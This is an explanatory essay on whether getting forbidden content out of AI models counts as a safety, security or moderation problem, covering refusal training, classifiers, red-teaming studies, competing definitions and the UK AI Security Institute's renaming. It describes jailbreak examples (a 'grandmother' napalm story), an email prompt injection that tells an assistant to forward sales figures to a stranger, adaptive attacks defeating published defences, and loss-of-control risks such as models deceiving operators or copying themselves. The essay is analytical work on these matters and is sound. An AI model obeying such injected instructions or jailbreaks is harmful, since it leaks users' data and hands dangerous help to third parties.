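# Is eliciting harmful content from AI a safety, security or moderation problem?

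## What content misuse is and the three names given to it

Content misuse is using an AI model to obtain text, code or images that the developer's rules or the law forbid. Common examples are malicious code, scripts for fraud, instructions for weapons and sexual images of real people made without their consent. Most of the models concerned are large language models, which generate text in response to a written request (a prompt), but image generators raise the same problem.

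Researchers, companies and governments disagree about what kind of failure this is. AI safety, in its narrow sense, means preventing unintended harm from AI, but in its broad sense it means preventing any serious harm, including from deliberate misuse. AI security means protecting AI systems against deliberate attack, although some bodies also use the phrase for protecting the public from attacks that use AI. Trust and safety is the work online services do to write content rules, detect violations, remove content and act against accounts. A forbidden answer can plausibly fall under any of these headings, and each field has its own specialists, testing methods and views on which harms are urgent.

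### How developers forbid content

A prohibition usually begins with a usage policy, the developer's published rules on what people may do with its model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers its Claude models, forbids users to write malware, design weapons, run phishing schemes or create intimate images of people without their consent. It also forbids some things that are legal in most places, such as erotic chat. Some rules depend on who is asking. A user may look for flaws in a computer system only with the owner's permission, and Anthropic lets users apply for access with adjusted safeguards for such work. The same code can therefore be either misuse or permitted work, and the wording of the request often doesn't show which.

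A published rule does not stop a model from answering, so developers also train the model to refuse. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes one method. The researchers asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies from a model in conversation and, at each turn, to mark the more harmful of two possible replies. They used these choices to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which replies people would judge worse. They then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which shifts the main model towards replies that score well. A separate set of conversations, in which workers picked the more helpful reply, kept the model from learning only to refuse.

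The next safeguard is classifiers, smaller automated systems that label requests or answers as allowed or forbidden. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several running at once during a conversation, each checking for one kind of violation. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) without blocking too many innocent requests. They do block some, and according to the usage policy, a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

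Developers can also act against a user's account. Anthropic, for example, may warn the user, slow or limit access, or close the account. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes automated actions against customers whose violations cross a threshold, and a queue of unclear cases for human reviewers. Some misuse is visible only across many messages, since a single message from an automated influence campaign may look like any other. The company therefore also summarizes individual interactions and looks for patterns across an account.

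### Jailbreaks, plain compliance and prompt injection

Safeguards can fail without any trickery, when the user simply asks and the model complies. The training may have left a gap, no classifier may cover the topic, or the developer may not have tried very hard to prevent that sort of content. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful responses than models also trained for harmlessness, as one would expect if refusal comes only with training.

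At other times the user gets past a safeguard that would have stopped the plain request. A prompting method that does this is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a series of posts by the software developer who named prompt injection, a different attack, describes a user who mentions a grandmother who used to read napalm recipes aloud and asks the model for a story like hers.

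Prompt injection harms the assistant's own user, who asked for nothing improper, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the one breaking the rules and any victim is usually somebody else. In Willison's example of prompt injection, a person has an AI assistant that can read and send email. A stranger sends a message telling the assistant to look up the latest sales figures and forward them to the stranger's address. The assistant may follow these instructions when it reads the message.

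Willison's technical criterion is whether an application combines untrusted text with its developer's trusted instructions. SQL injection, an older attack on databases, similarly mixes hostile input into a legitimate command. The distinction matters in practice because a company that buys a filter trained on known jailbreaks may block the grandmother story but let the email through.

In the March 2024 post that drew this distinction, Willison also thought jailbreaking was much less dangerous. He thought the usual result was an embarrassing screenshot, and that determined criminals had plenty of other sources. That judgement holds only as long as the capability gain stays small, i.e., as long as a model's help takes a wrongdoer only a little further than the tools already available.

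Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. Some of a chatbot's restrictions are in standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's text, and a user who overrides those instructions has arguably done both. As a result, the terms are used inconsistently. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, recalled having long treated jailbreaking as the kind of prompt injection that breaks a company's terms of service, but abandoned that view after an online exchange. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two standard references for security staff, the OWASP list of risks in language-model applications and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, still classify jailbreaking under prompt injection. That classification has some technical basis, because both attacks can exploit the same weakness. Willison (2026)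 reports research by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell which found that models cannot reliably distinguish their privileged instructions from untrusted input.

### Content misuse as a safety failure

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out a research agenda for accidents rather than deliberate misuse. It defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" of AI systems. It illustrates five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess.

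*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) mentions malicious people only near the end, in a list of related problems. It uses "security" for what an adversary can do to a machine-learning system and "abuse" for how to prevent people from using such systems to attack or harm others. Each gets a line and some references, beside privacy and fairness, with a call for more work. One of the paper's examples of an accident is a language model that produces offensive text with full confidence that the text is unproblematic. The paper therefore counted a model that insulted people unprompted as a safety problem, but placed a person's use of a model to hurt somebody under a related topic. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which tested three of the original problems against real cases, still described the accident taxonomy as commonly cited.

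The line moved in 2022. Bai and colleagues made harmlessness a goal of alignment training (training that brings a model's behaviour into line with what people want), and they asked crowdworkers to provoke either toxic language or help with a harmful plan, such as a bank robbery. One dataset and one score now covered both kinds of harm. Amodei and Olah co-wrote this paper too, so the change happened within a single research tradition. *Constitutional AI*, published that December, kept the aim of an assistant that is both helpful and harmless.

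Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, then measured how well the training withstood attack. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. The researchers had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to extract something harmful from models of three sizes, some with protective measures and some without. Among models trained by reinforcement learning, larger ones were harder to provoke than smaller ones, but the other types showed no such trend. The most resistant models at any size were those that generated 16 answers and kept only the least harmful, though the researchers judged that these often stayed harmless by being evasive.

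This work is the basis for calling content misuse a safety failure. The developer set out to make a harmless model, trained and tested it for that purpose, and then released one that gives harmful help. The user's motives affect the consequences but do not create the defect, because a model that will explain how to build a bomb is unsafe before anyone with bad intentions asks. Older branches of engineering lend this view some support. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026), which compares the terms "safety" and "security" across technical standards, describes safety as the absence of intolerable harm under both intended use and foreseeable misuse. A company that opens a chatbot to the public can foresee that someone will ask it how to build a bomb.

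It is hard to say what "harmless" requires, and Bai and colleagues left their workers to decide. They also found that a preference model trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking out helpful answers, and vice versa. A model that refuses everything is harmless but useless. Developers deliberately accept some risk in exchange for usefulness, so content misuse is seldom a clear-cut failure.

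### Content misuse as a security breach

Security specialists have a more settled vocabulary, which grew out of protecting information. According to Zhao, the international standard ISO/IEC 27000 defines information security as the preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability. This means that outsiders cannot read the information, nobody can alter it without permission, and rightful users can get it when they need it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies this triad to AI and adds the elements of any security problem: an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to exploit it, and a vulnerability that lets the adversary succeed.

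A jailbreak fits that description rather well. The developer has put up a barrier, and a person studies it, finds a weakness and gets through. Zhao notes that the classic paper by Saltzer and Schroeder on protecting information in computers dealt with unauthorised use as well as unauthorised modification, and a jailbreak is unauthorised use in the most literal sense. Lin and colleagues, who want to divide safety from security by intent, give as their prime example of misuse in the security sense an attacker who forces a model past its filters to obtain malicious code. (They call the technique prompt injection; under Willison's definitions it would be a jailbreak.)

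The best argument for the security label is that jailbreaks need different testing from ordinary faults. An engineer can reduce the average rate of ordinary faults, but an adversary will search for any that remain. Willison therefore considers a protection that works 99% of the time a failure. He cites a 2025 study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues that tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. When the attacks could adapt to each defence over many attempts, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the majority had near-zero failure rates in their original evaluations. One defence failed against 8% of a fixed set of attacks and 100% of the adaptive ones. A developer who treats jailbreaks as random faults and tests with a fixed list of bad prompts will therefore overestimate how well the system is protected.

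Content misuse fits the triad itself less well. A jailbreak usually leaves confidentiality and availability intact, since it need not expose the developer's secrets and does not take the service down. Integrity applies only if we stretch it to cover the model's intended behaviour. Under a rule of thumb that Zhao borrows from Bloomfield and Rushby, who write on assurance for critical systems, safety concerns harm that the system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that the surroundings do to the system. Content misuse involves both, since the user subverts the system and its output then injures a third party. But if the model simply complied, the user had no barrier to defeat. A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image suffers the same harm either way, but a security team may see an incident only if the user defeated a barrier.

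### Content misuse as a matter for trust and safety

Online platforms were dealing with forbidden content long before chatbots, and researchers in 2022 openly borrowed from them. Ganguli and colleagues interviewed trust-and-safety professionals and read the literature on the strain of reviewing disturbing material, and on that basis gave their reviewers content warnings, previews and a shared chat group. They also drew on industry moderation guidelines for the 20 labels reviewers used to sort the attacks. The most frequent labels were discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, unethical but non-violent conduct, and bullying, all of which could appear in a social network's rules. The dataset contained no attempts to obtain harmful code.

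Calling content misuse a moderation problem means treating it mainly as a customer breaking the terms of a service. Anthropic's policy lists jailbreaking under abuse of the platform, alongside ban evasion and stolen payment methods. The service has to notice and respond, as with any other violation, and it need not wait for a perfect model. This approach has two advantages. It covers jailbreaks and cases where the model simply complies with a harmful request equally well, because what matters is whether the content was forbidden. It also allows for the fact that somebody has to judge what is forbidden, and that people judge differently. When Ganguli and colleagues had several people rate the same 1,000 conversations, agreement on whether an attack had succeeded was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and only 0.55 under the most favourable way of counting. Moderators handle such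 disagreement every day through written guidelines and second reviews, but it is much more awkward for a security team that wants to mark a flaw as fixed.

But moderation only works if the developer runs the model as a service. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download has no accounts to suspend and no traffic to monitor. Even on a service, an account is closed only after the misuse has happened. That may be acceptable when dealing with a spammer, who needs to keep producing, but not with someone who needed a single answer about a pathogen.

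Large developers use more than one approach. Anthropic's Safeguards team includes specialists in policy, enforcement, engineering and threat intelligence. The team runs what it calls "safety evaluations" to check whether the model keeps to the usage policy on subjects such as self-harm and child exploitation. For cyberattacks and weapons, it works with governments and private industry on separate risk assessments of how much the model adds to an attacker's abilities. A related research group at Anthropic studies both resistance to jailbreaks and monitoring for misuse and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

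### Two words in English, one in other languages

People can use the English terms in nearly opposite ways. In *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues*, a practitioner's glossary, Thacker defines AI safety as preventing models from saying harmful things, such as how to make bombs, and uses AI security as the name for the whole field. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* makes safety the broader term. In that report, safety includes preventing malicious use, and security means resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks.

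Many languages use one word for both safety and security. Spiekermann lists German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad*, Portuguese *segurança* and Swedish *säkerhet*. A foreign contributor to the German collection *Security Culture* wondered whether a *Sicherheitskultur* protects people from danger or prevents breaches of a system of protections. Chinese uses *anquan* for both, which makes it hard to translate even the British government's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. Zhao proposes reserving *anquan* for safety and calling security *anbao*, a word already used for guarding people and premises.

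Zhao is worried more about engineering than translation. Suppose reviewers are examining a claim that a self-driving car has a countermeasure for every identified hazard. An attacker who gets a false software update past the signature check could invalidate that claim. But if the reviewers' papers describe everything as an *anquan* problem, they may only ask whether the list of hazards is complete, and never who might attack the car.

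## A proposal to separate safety from security by intent

In June 2025, Lin and two colleagues at Ohio State University proposed using "safety" for work on unintended harm and "security" for work on intentional harm. They hoped this distinction would help funders, regulators and researchers match their methods to each kind of harm.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on the deliberate use of AI to do harm, had already contrasted its subject with a safety literature about unintended harm. Lin and colleagues turned this contrast into formal definitions and applied them to chatbots. Under their definitions, jailbreaks are a security problem.

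### The definitions and the analogy behind them

The proposal defines AI safety as the property of a system "to avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. It defines AI security as the property of withstanding intentional attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations, so that confidentiality, integrity and availability are preserved.

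They explain the difference with an example from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message, *m*, over a noisy line. She also sends a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), so that Bob can tell whether noise has damaged the message. The checksum is a short number that anyone can calculate from the message with a public formula. Bob applies the formula to the message he received, *m′*, and checks whether CRC(*m′*) equals *S*. If it doesn't, he knows something went wrong on the way.

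The checksum is useless against Eve, who controls the line and wants to deceive Bob. She can write her own message, calculate its checksum with the same public formula and send both. Bob's check will then succeed. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key, *k*, known only to her and Bob. Eve can still alter the message, but she can't calculate a matching code. A longer checksum would help against noise but not against Eve, even though both may do the same damage.

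An attack on an AI system involves an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability, and Lin and colleagues define the asset generously. It can be the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the training data, the computers that run it or the functions it performs. When they put the elements together, they ask whether an attacker can manipulate the AI's behaviour, and they mark the behaviour itself as an asset. This is what lets jailbreaks in. A jailbreak need not steal or damage anything the developer owns, but it does give the user control over behaviour that the developer meant to control. (NIST, the American standards agency, gets to a similar place by counting misuse among attackers' goals.)

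A table in the paper applies the definitions to medical AI, self-driving cars and chatbots. The safety problems it lists for chatbots are invented facts, toxic or discriminatory output from failed alignment, and "inherently harmful instructions". The security problems are jailbreaking, prompt injection, leaks of confidential data, and deliberate use of the chatbot to produce disinformation or malicious code. Under these definitions, abusing a user who asked about the weather is a safety failure, and writing malware for a jailbreaker is a security failure. It is less clear how to classify giving bomb instructions to someone who simply asks for them, since the instructions are inherently harmful and the misuse is deliberate.

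### The argument, step by step

Lin and colleagues never set out a formal argument about content misuse, but their reasoning comes to this:

1. Harms from AI divide into those that somebody intended and those that nobody did.
2. Harms of different origin need different tools, so different fields should handle them.
3. A person who deliberately gets forbidden content out of a model acts with intent.
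4. Content misuse therefore belongs to security.

The weak point is the word "intent", because a user can intend to hurt somebody, to obtain text that the rules forbid, or to defeat a safeguard. The argument works well for a criminal who jailbreaks a model to get malware, since that user intends all three. It has problems when a user intends some of these but not others.

### Do harms divide by intent?

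Suppose a curious student and a criminal use the same jailbreak and get the same instructions for breaking into a company's server. Lin and colleagues describe security as concerning malicious actors with harmful purposes, so the criminal's conversation is a security problem and the student's apparently isn't. But the developer usually can't tell the users apart, because their transcripts are identical, and it has to fix the same weakness in either case.

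Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had already called this a grey area in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, which Lin and colleagues build on. Some people feed hostile input to a system out of curiosity or for fun and still cause real trouble, as when users goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into offensive posts in 2016. We could count the student as an adversary for defeating a safeguard on purpose. That is probably the best fix, but the distinction between safety and security would then no longer depend on whether someone intends harm.

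The safety definition covers "unintended" outcomes but doesn't specify whose intention counts. The criminal intended the break-in, but the developer didn't, and almost every jailbreak produces a harmful outcome that the developer did not intend. The same break-in can therefore meet both the safety and the security definitions.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a paper on fixed rules for AI agents (systems that act through other software), distinguishes the two words in much the same way but draws a different conclusion. It defines a rule against deleting files as a safety requirement if the concern is that the agent might make a mistake, and as a security requirement if the concern is an attacker. The label depends on the source of risk being considered, "not on how the constraint is written". The researchers therefore chose not to use the definitions to decide which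 rules to study.

Older industries have found the division between safety and security somewhat useful. According to Qi and colleagues, nuclear negotiators have long handled accidents and malicious acts separately, and aviation has one set of rules for airworthiness and another for screening passengers. The American regulator of medical devices already had a framework for managing risk, but in 2014 it still had to issue guidance to make sure manufacturers considered cyberattacks. People who think mainly about accidents tend to forget attackers. Designers therefore have good reason to consider both, but doing so doesn't require sorting each incident by the user's motive.

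### Do different origins need different tools?

The checksum analogy is strong here, and Qi and colleagues describe the mathematics behind it. To train a model to refuse, a developer typically collects many forbidden requests and adjusts the model's settings, *θ*, to minimise E[*L*(*θ*, *x*)], the average loss over requests *x* from that fixed collection. The loss measures how far the model's answer is from the wanted one. Against an adversary, the developer has to minimise max *L*(*θ*, *x*), the loss on the worst request the adversary can find. A rare failure hardly affects the average loss but can determine the worst-case loss.

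Safeguards against content misuse don't divide by intent, however, because safety tools also deal with a good share of intentional misuse. Lin and colleagues list reinforcement learning from human feedback, Constitutional AI and content filters as safety tools. Their security tools include input checks and adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks. But when a malicious user asks plainly for malware, refusal training and filters are the first defenses, and they often work. Qi and colleagues describe refusal training as a core safeguard in almost all major commercial models, and it is effective against bad actors as long as they don't try to get around it.

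Testing is also hard to classify as safety or security. Lin and colleagues list red teaming under security and cite Ganguli and colleagues' work with crowdworkers. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, puts such work under safety, even though the paper comes from a security company, Trail of Bits. Khlaaf points out that a red team in cybersecurity tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack. People who probe a language model for harmful outputs are instead exploring what harm the model could do, which Khlaaf would rather call boundary or stress testing.

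The right tools seem to depend mostly on how hard the user is trying, and a bored student may try much harder than a malicious user.

### Is every deliberate request an attack?

Someone who asks an image generator for a sexual picture of a colleague intends to wrong that colleague. But if the generator simply complies, as xAI's chatbot Grok did with requests for sexual pictures of real people, the user has not attacked the system's data, algorithms or operations.

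If malicious intent is enough to make eliciting harmful content a security problem, the security team becomes responsible for cases in which there is no broken safeguard to fix. If security also requires an attack on the system, the most careless developers will have the fewest security failures, because nobody needs to jailbreak a model that has no safeguards.

A user in distress who asks for advice on self-harm also makes a deliberate request, and may well intend harm, though not to anyone else. On a literal reading of the argument, this person is both the adversary and the victim. Lin and colleagues would presumably call the case a safety matter, since they place harm from foreseeable, non-hostile use there. They would surely be right, because the person needs a careful reply and perhaps a helpline, and suspending their account could make things worse. But then a deliberate request is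 not enough to make a case a security matter, and the user must also be hostile. If the same person keeps rephrasing the request until the model complies, they have bypassed a safeguard on purpose but without any hostility.

Refusals can also fail when nobody is trying to get anything forbidden. A user might ask which household cleaners work well together, and a model that would refuse a direct request for poisonous gas might give them a recipe for it. This is a safety failure by any definition, but once someone notices the gap, they can exploit it deliberately. Lin and colleagues allow for this when they describe safety flaws that attackers later use, and a cycle in which each repair may open new weaknesses. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which also separates intentional from unintentional harm, likewise discusses when a loss of safety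 becomes a security problem. Under a strict rule of intent, the same defect would move from safety to security once someone exploited it deliberately, and a company with separate teams would have to decide whether to hand it over.

### Misuse at the intersection

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it is complicated to decide whether a particular misuse is a safety failure or a security failure. They write in one diagram caption that "Misuse often lies at the intersection", and they note that both unintended flaws and intentional exploitation contribute to it. When an attacker gets past a chatbot's filters and obtains harmful instructions, they call the bypass a security breach and the output a danger to safety. They recommend joint risk management, with safety engineers and cybersecurity experts on the same teams.

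This position is weaker than the conclusion that content misuse belongs to security, and easier to defend. A jailbreak has at least two causes, a flaw that nobody intended and a person who exploited it. A developer can separate these causes by intent to check that it has considered both, but the distinction doesn't determine which team should respond to a reported jailbreak.

### "Safety" or "security" as the name for everything

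Lin and colleagues wanted to correct the usage in *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), an evidence review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit in Britain. Its glossary defines safety as avoiding harmful outputs, and the examples include giving users dangerous information, serving "nefarious purposes" and malfunctioning where the stakes are high. Lin and colleagues quote and seem to approve of its narrow definition of security as resilience to technical interference, although it is doubtful whether a cleverly worded request counts as such interference.

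The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026, eight months after the proposal, and did not adopt it. It defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and leaves the definition of security unchanged. Its expanded entry on robustness now includes withstanding malicious users who try to make a system act harmfully. These changes made the broad meaning of safety more explicit, although the new edition covers fewer subjects and leaves out bias, privacy and copyright.

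The 2026 edition disagrees with Lin and colleagues less than it seems to. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (those that arise from how AI changes society), and it defines malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally. It therefore also draws a line by intent, in roughly the same place as they do, but it calls both sides safety. The advantage is that a harmful answer counts as a safety matter before anyone has worked out what the user wanted.

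The disadvantage, which Qi and colleagues had pointed out in 2024, is that others may understand "safety" more narrowly. Researchers might call for "AI safety" rules and assume these cover attacks, while officials from a field where safety means avoiding accidents write rules that leave attackers out. Engineers can make the same omission. Qi and colleagues searched Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of attacks on AI.

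Thacker's 2023 glossary reverses the hierarchy by making AI security the name of the whole field. Thacker wanted to help learners find the right material and job applicants find the right posts, and did not sort anything by motive. Thacker's scheme and the international report's differ on which term covers the whole field, but under both, a model that explains how to make a bomb has failed at safety, whether a student or a criminal asked.

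### Separating the jailbreak from the harm

Qi and colleagues offer a way to describe one incident as both a safety and a security problem. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, they define safety and security by the direction of harm (out of the system or into it), and they treat the presence of an adversary as a separate question.

They use bomb instructions to show why this matters. Critics of jailbreak research had objected that the instructions people extracted from models were too naive to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is itself a critical property of the system, so anyone who breaks it has exposed a security failure even if the answer is useless. They also argue that studying guardrails separately from harm prepares developers for models whose answers will be more dangerous. Later developments support this reasoning. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies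 added safeguards to new models in 2025 because the companies could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

This approach handles the hard cases better than intent does. The student and the criminal broke the same guardrail, so the developer has the same security failure to repair. If the model complied without any guardrail being broken, the failure is only a safety failure. The case of the user in distress is a safety problem, and also a security problem if a safeguard failed under pressure. The user's motive still matters for deciding how to respond to the user, but the developer doesn't need it to describe what went wrong. The drawback is that many incidents will have two labels and possibly two owners.

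Legal liability may depend on the same distinction. Qi and colleagues suggest that an American company that built no guardrails could be liable when its model causes harm, but one that followed best practice might not be if users bypassed its guardrails, because the users' actions could break the causal link between the company and the harm. They stress that the law is unsettled. If courts took this view, developers would have a financial reason to describe content misuse as an attack on them.

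Khlaaf also separates safety from security by the direction of harm, and explicitly rejects the idea that safety means preventing accidents. A system can meet its specification and still be dangerous. Khlaaf's definition therefore covers an image generator whose developer decided to allow sexual pictures of real people. Lin and colleagues might miss this case because they define safety by unintended outcomes.

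### Definitions since the proposal

In November 2025, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera published *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*. They began with a division similar to that of Lin and colleagues. Safety covered undesirable behaviour such as harmful content, bias and invented facts, and security covered adversarial threats and misuse. A deliberate request for forbidden content falls under both, since it is misuse that aims at harmful content. On the same page they widened safety to include adversarial harm, and a few pages later they said they would use the two terms interchangeably.

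The same difficulty appears in their data. They released 10,796 records of test runs with an AI research assistant, divided into a security part and a safety part. The safety part contains their deliberate attempts to make the assistant produce forbidden content, 200 in each of 11 categories. Under their opening definitions, these attacks would have belonged to security. The researchers seem to have sorted the runs by the kind of harm at stake, which is what a content filter has to recognise.

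A month later Cisco (2025) published a framework that defines AI security as protecting systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity. It defines AI safety as keeping their behaviour in line with human values and ethics. "Unauthorised use" could include anything that breaks a usage policy, with or without a jailbreak. Whether something is a security problem would then depend on permission rather than intent, but a harmful answer would also be a safety failure.

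*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, adopts the definitions of Lin and colleagues and contrasts accidents with intentional threats. Others worry that "security" is becoming as vague as "safety". *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern* (2026), a post by the founder of the Australian company Mileva Security Labs, lists three current meanings of "security": protecting AI systems from manipulation, using AI for cyberattack or defence, and preventing foreign states from stealing models from AI companies. The founder fears that concern about theft will draw attention away from weaknesses in the systems, including jailbreaks. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it suggests that classifying jailbreaks as a security problem would not guarantee them attention.

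*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published by Maple, Yucel and colleagues in October 2026 for the industry consortium MLCommons, does not consider users' motives. It treats the type of harm and the method of attack as independent, so any attack can be combined with any harm. The safety evaluation uses plain requests and assesses the answers regardless of the user's intent. The jailbreak evaluation applies known attack methods to the same requests and measures how much worse the answers become.

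The researchers gave eight downloadable models 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the altered ones. These rates don't measure how often real users get harmful answers, because the researchers had screened the requests in advance and the automated judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. But the rate for plain requests was more than half the rate for altered ones, so a team that looked only for jailbreaks would have missed a large part of the problem. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to altered requests than to plain ones, possibly because the jailbreak style triggered refusals regardless of what was requested.

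## Britain's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. This was four months before Lin and colleagues published their proposal, and the government used "security" in a different sense from theirs. The institute, a government research body set up in November 2023, tests the most advanced AI models, often before their release, and advises ministers on the risks, but it is not a regulator.

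### What the government announced

In its press release for the speech, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government says the new name reflects a focus on serious risks "with security implications". Its examples are the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

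The institute would also get a criminal misuse team, which would do research jointly with the Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing. The team would study, among other subjects, the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Earlier that month, the government had said it would outlaw owning AI tools optimised for that purpose. To assess the risks of the most advanced models, the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It would also work with the rest of the national security community, including the National Cyber Security Centre.

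The government also said the institute would not deal with "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle (2025) repeated this on 24 February in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that the technology department would address bias through other work, including its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on remedies for discrimination, and its programme on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. Kyle had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not the developer lets people download them.

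### Security from what?

Lin and colleagues are concerned with attacks on the AI system, whereas Kyle's examples are all attacks on people or on the state that use AI as a tool. Prompt injection is a clear security failure under the academic definition, but it would interest Kyle's institute only if it led to something grave. Protecting AI systems was at least partly the job of one of the partners, the National Cyber Security Centre, since the government described it as the national authority on cyber security, "including AI".

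The British usage also covers cases where nobody has defeated a safeguard. A model that tells anyone who asks how to grow a dangerous virus plainly belongs on Kyle's list, because the test is how serious the harm is and whether it is the business of the police, the armed forces or the intelligence services. This avoids the difficulty that Lin and colleagues have with plain compliance.

Under this test, weapons instructions, malicious code, fraud scripts and sexual images of children are inside the new remit. Stereotypes, slurs and political slant are mostly outside it, unless they form part of a crime. That exclusion is large when measured by attempts rather than casualties, since discrimination and hate speech were the most frequent labels on the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected in 2022. Sexual images of adults made without their consent are harder to place because neither the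 press release nor the letter mentions them, although the phrase "crimes such as" could cover them.

### Whether the work changed

Ministers presented the renaming as both continuity and change, and the two accounts are hard to reconcile. Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and in the same sentence promised a "renewed focus". Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, said it had focused on security from the start. In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". But the government was also setting up a new team, and it said that national security and protection from crime would become founding principles of its approach to AI "from today".

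Some of the documents from 2023 support Hogarth. The institute came out of a summit that Britain hosted that November, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* limited the summit's main business to misuse and loss of control, meaning systems that escape human direction. It left misinformation and bias to existing international forums. The institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), put both "AI safety and security" in scope and listed four priorities for early testing:

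- **Dual-use capabilities:** how far a model could help with cybercrime, chemistry and biology, persuasion, large disinformation campaigns or getting hold of weapons.
- **Societal impacts:** psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, effects on democracy and systemic discrimination.
- **System safety and security:** how well safeguards withstand people who try to break them, and what to do about the weaknesses.
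- **Loss of control:** whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

Content misuse comes under dual-use capabilities as well as system safety and security, so it was part of the institute's work well before the renaming. The department also used "security" there in a sense close to Lin and colleagues', to mean the strength of safeguards and the protection of model weights.

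The second item on the list is harder to reconcile with Kyle's "always". When the institute was launched, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised research on all the risks, starting with "social harms like bias and misinformation". The founding paper also suggested developing techniques to analyse training data for bias. Plans are weak evidence of the institute's actual work, but it did act on some of them. In an early progress report, the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, would join to lead its work on societal impacts. Meyer (2025) recalls in the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had also invited grant applications on subjects such as the manipulation of public opinion and biased AI in emergency services.

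So bias had been in the remit until Kyle removed it. The examples given in Munich also omitted large disinformation campaigns, a testing priority in 2023. However, fraud and child sexual abuse were not among the 2023 priorities, so the renaming added some kinds of content misuse and removed other content harms. The claim that the work "won't change" was roughly true for weapons, cyber-attacks and safeguards.

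The press release did not mention loss of control, and Meyer concluded that the institute no longer seemed to be working on the danger of AI "running amok". Ten days later, Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 in his letter and warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people. Loss of control therefore stayed in the institute's remit. The new name describes this work poorly, because a model that slips out of its operators' control without any human attacker is close to a pure case of safety in the narrow sense.

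### Objections to the new name

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told Meyer that the government no longer seemed to prioritise bias and discrimination. Birtwistle feared that a range of harms the government had promised to tackle through the institute would go unaddressed, and saw no clear plan for dealing with them elsewhere. Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, also objected to the narrower remit, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025).

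In his letter, Kyle only partly answers Birtwistle. He names two programmes that deal with bias, but as he describes them, one supports the development of remedies and the other encourages responsible adoption across the economy. Neither gives a government team early access to a leading model to look for discrimination, which is roughly what the 2023 paper proposed.

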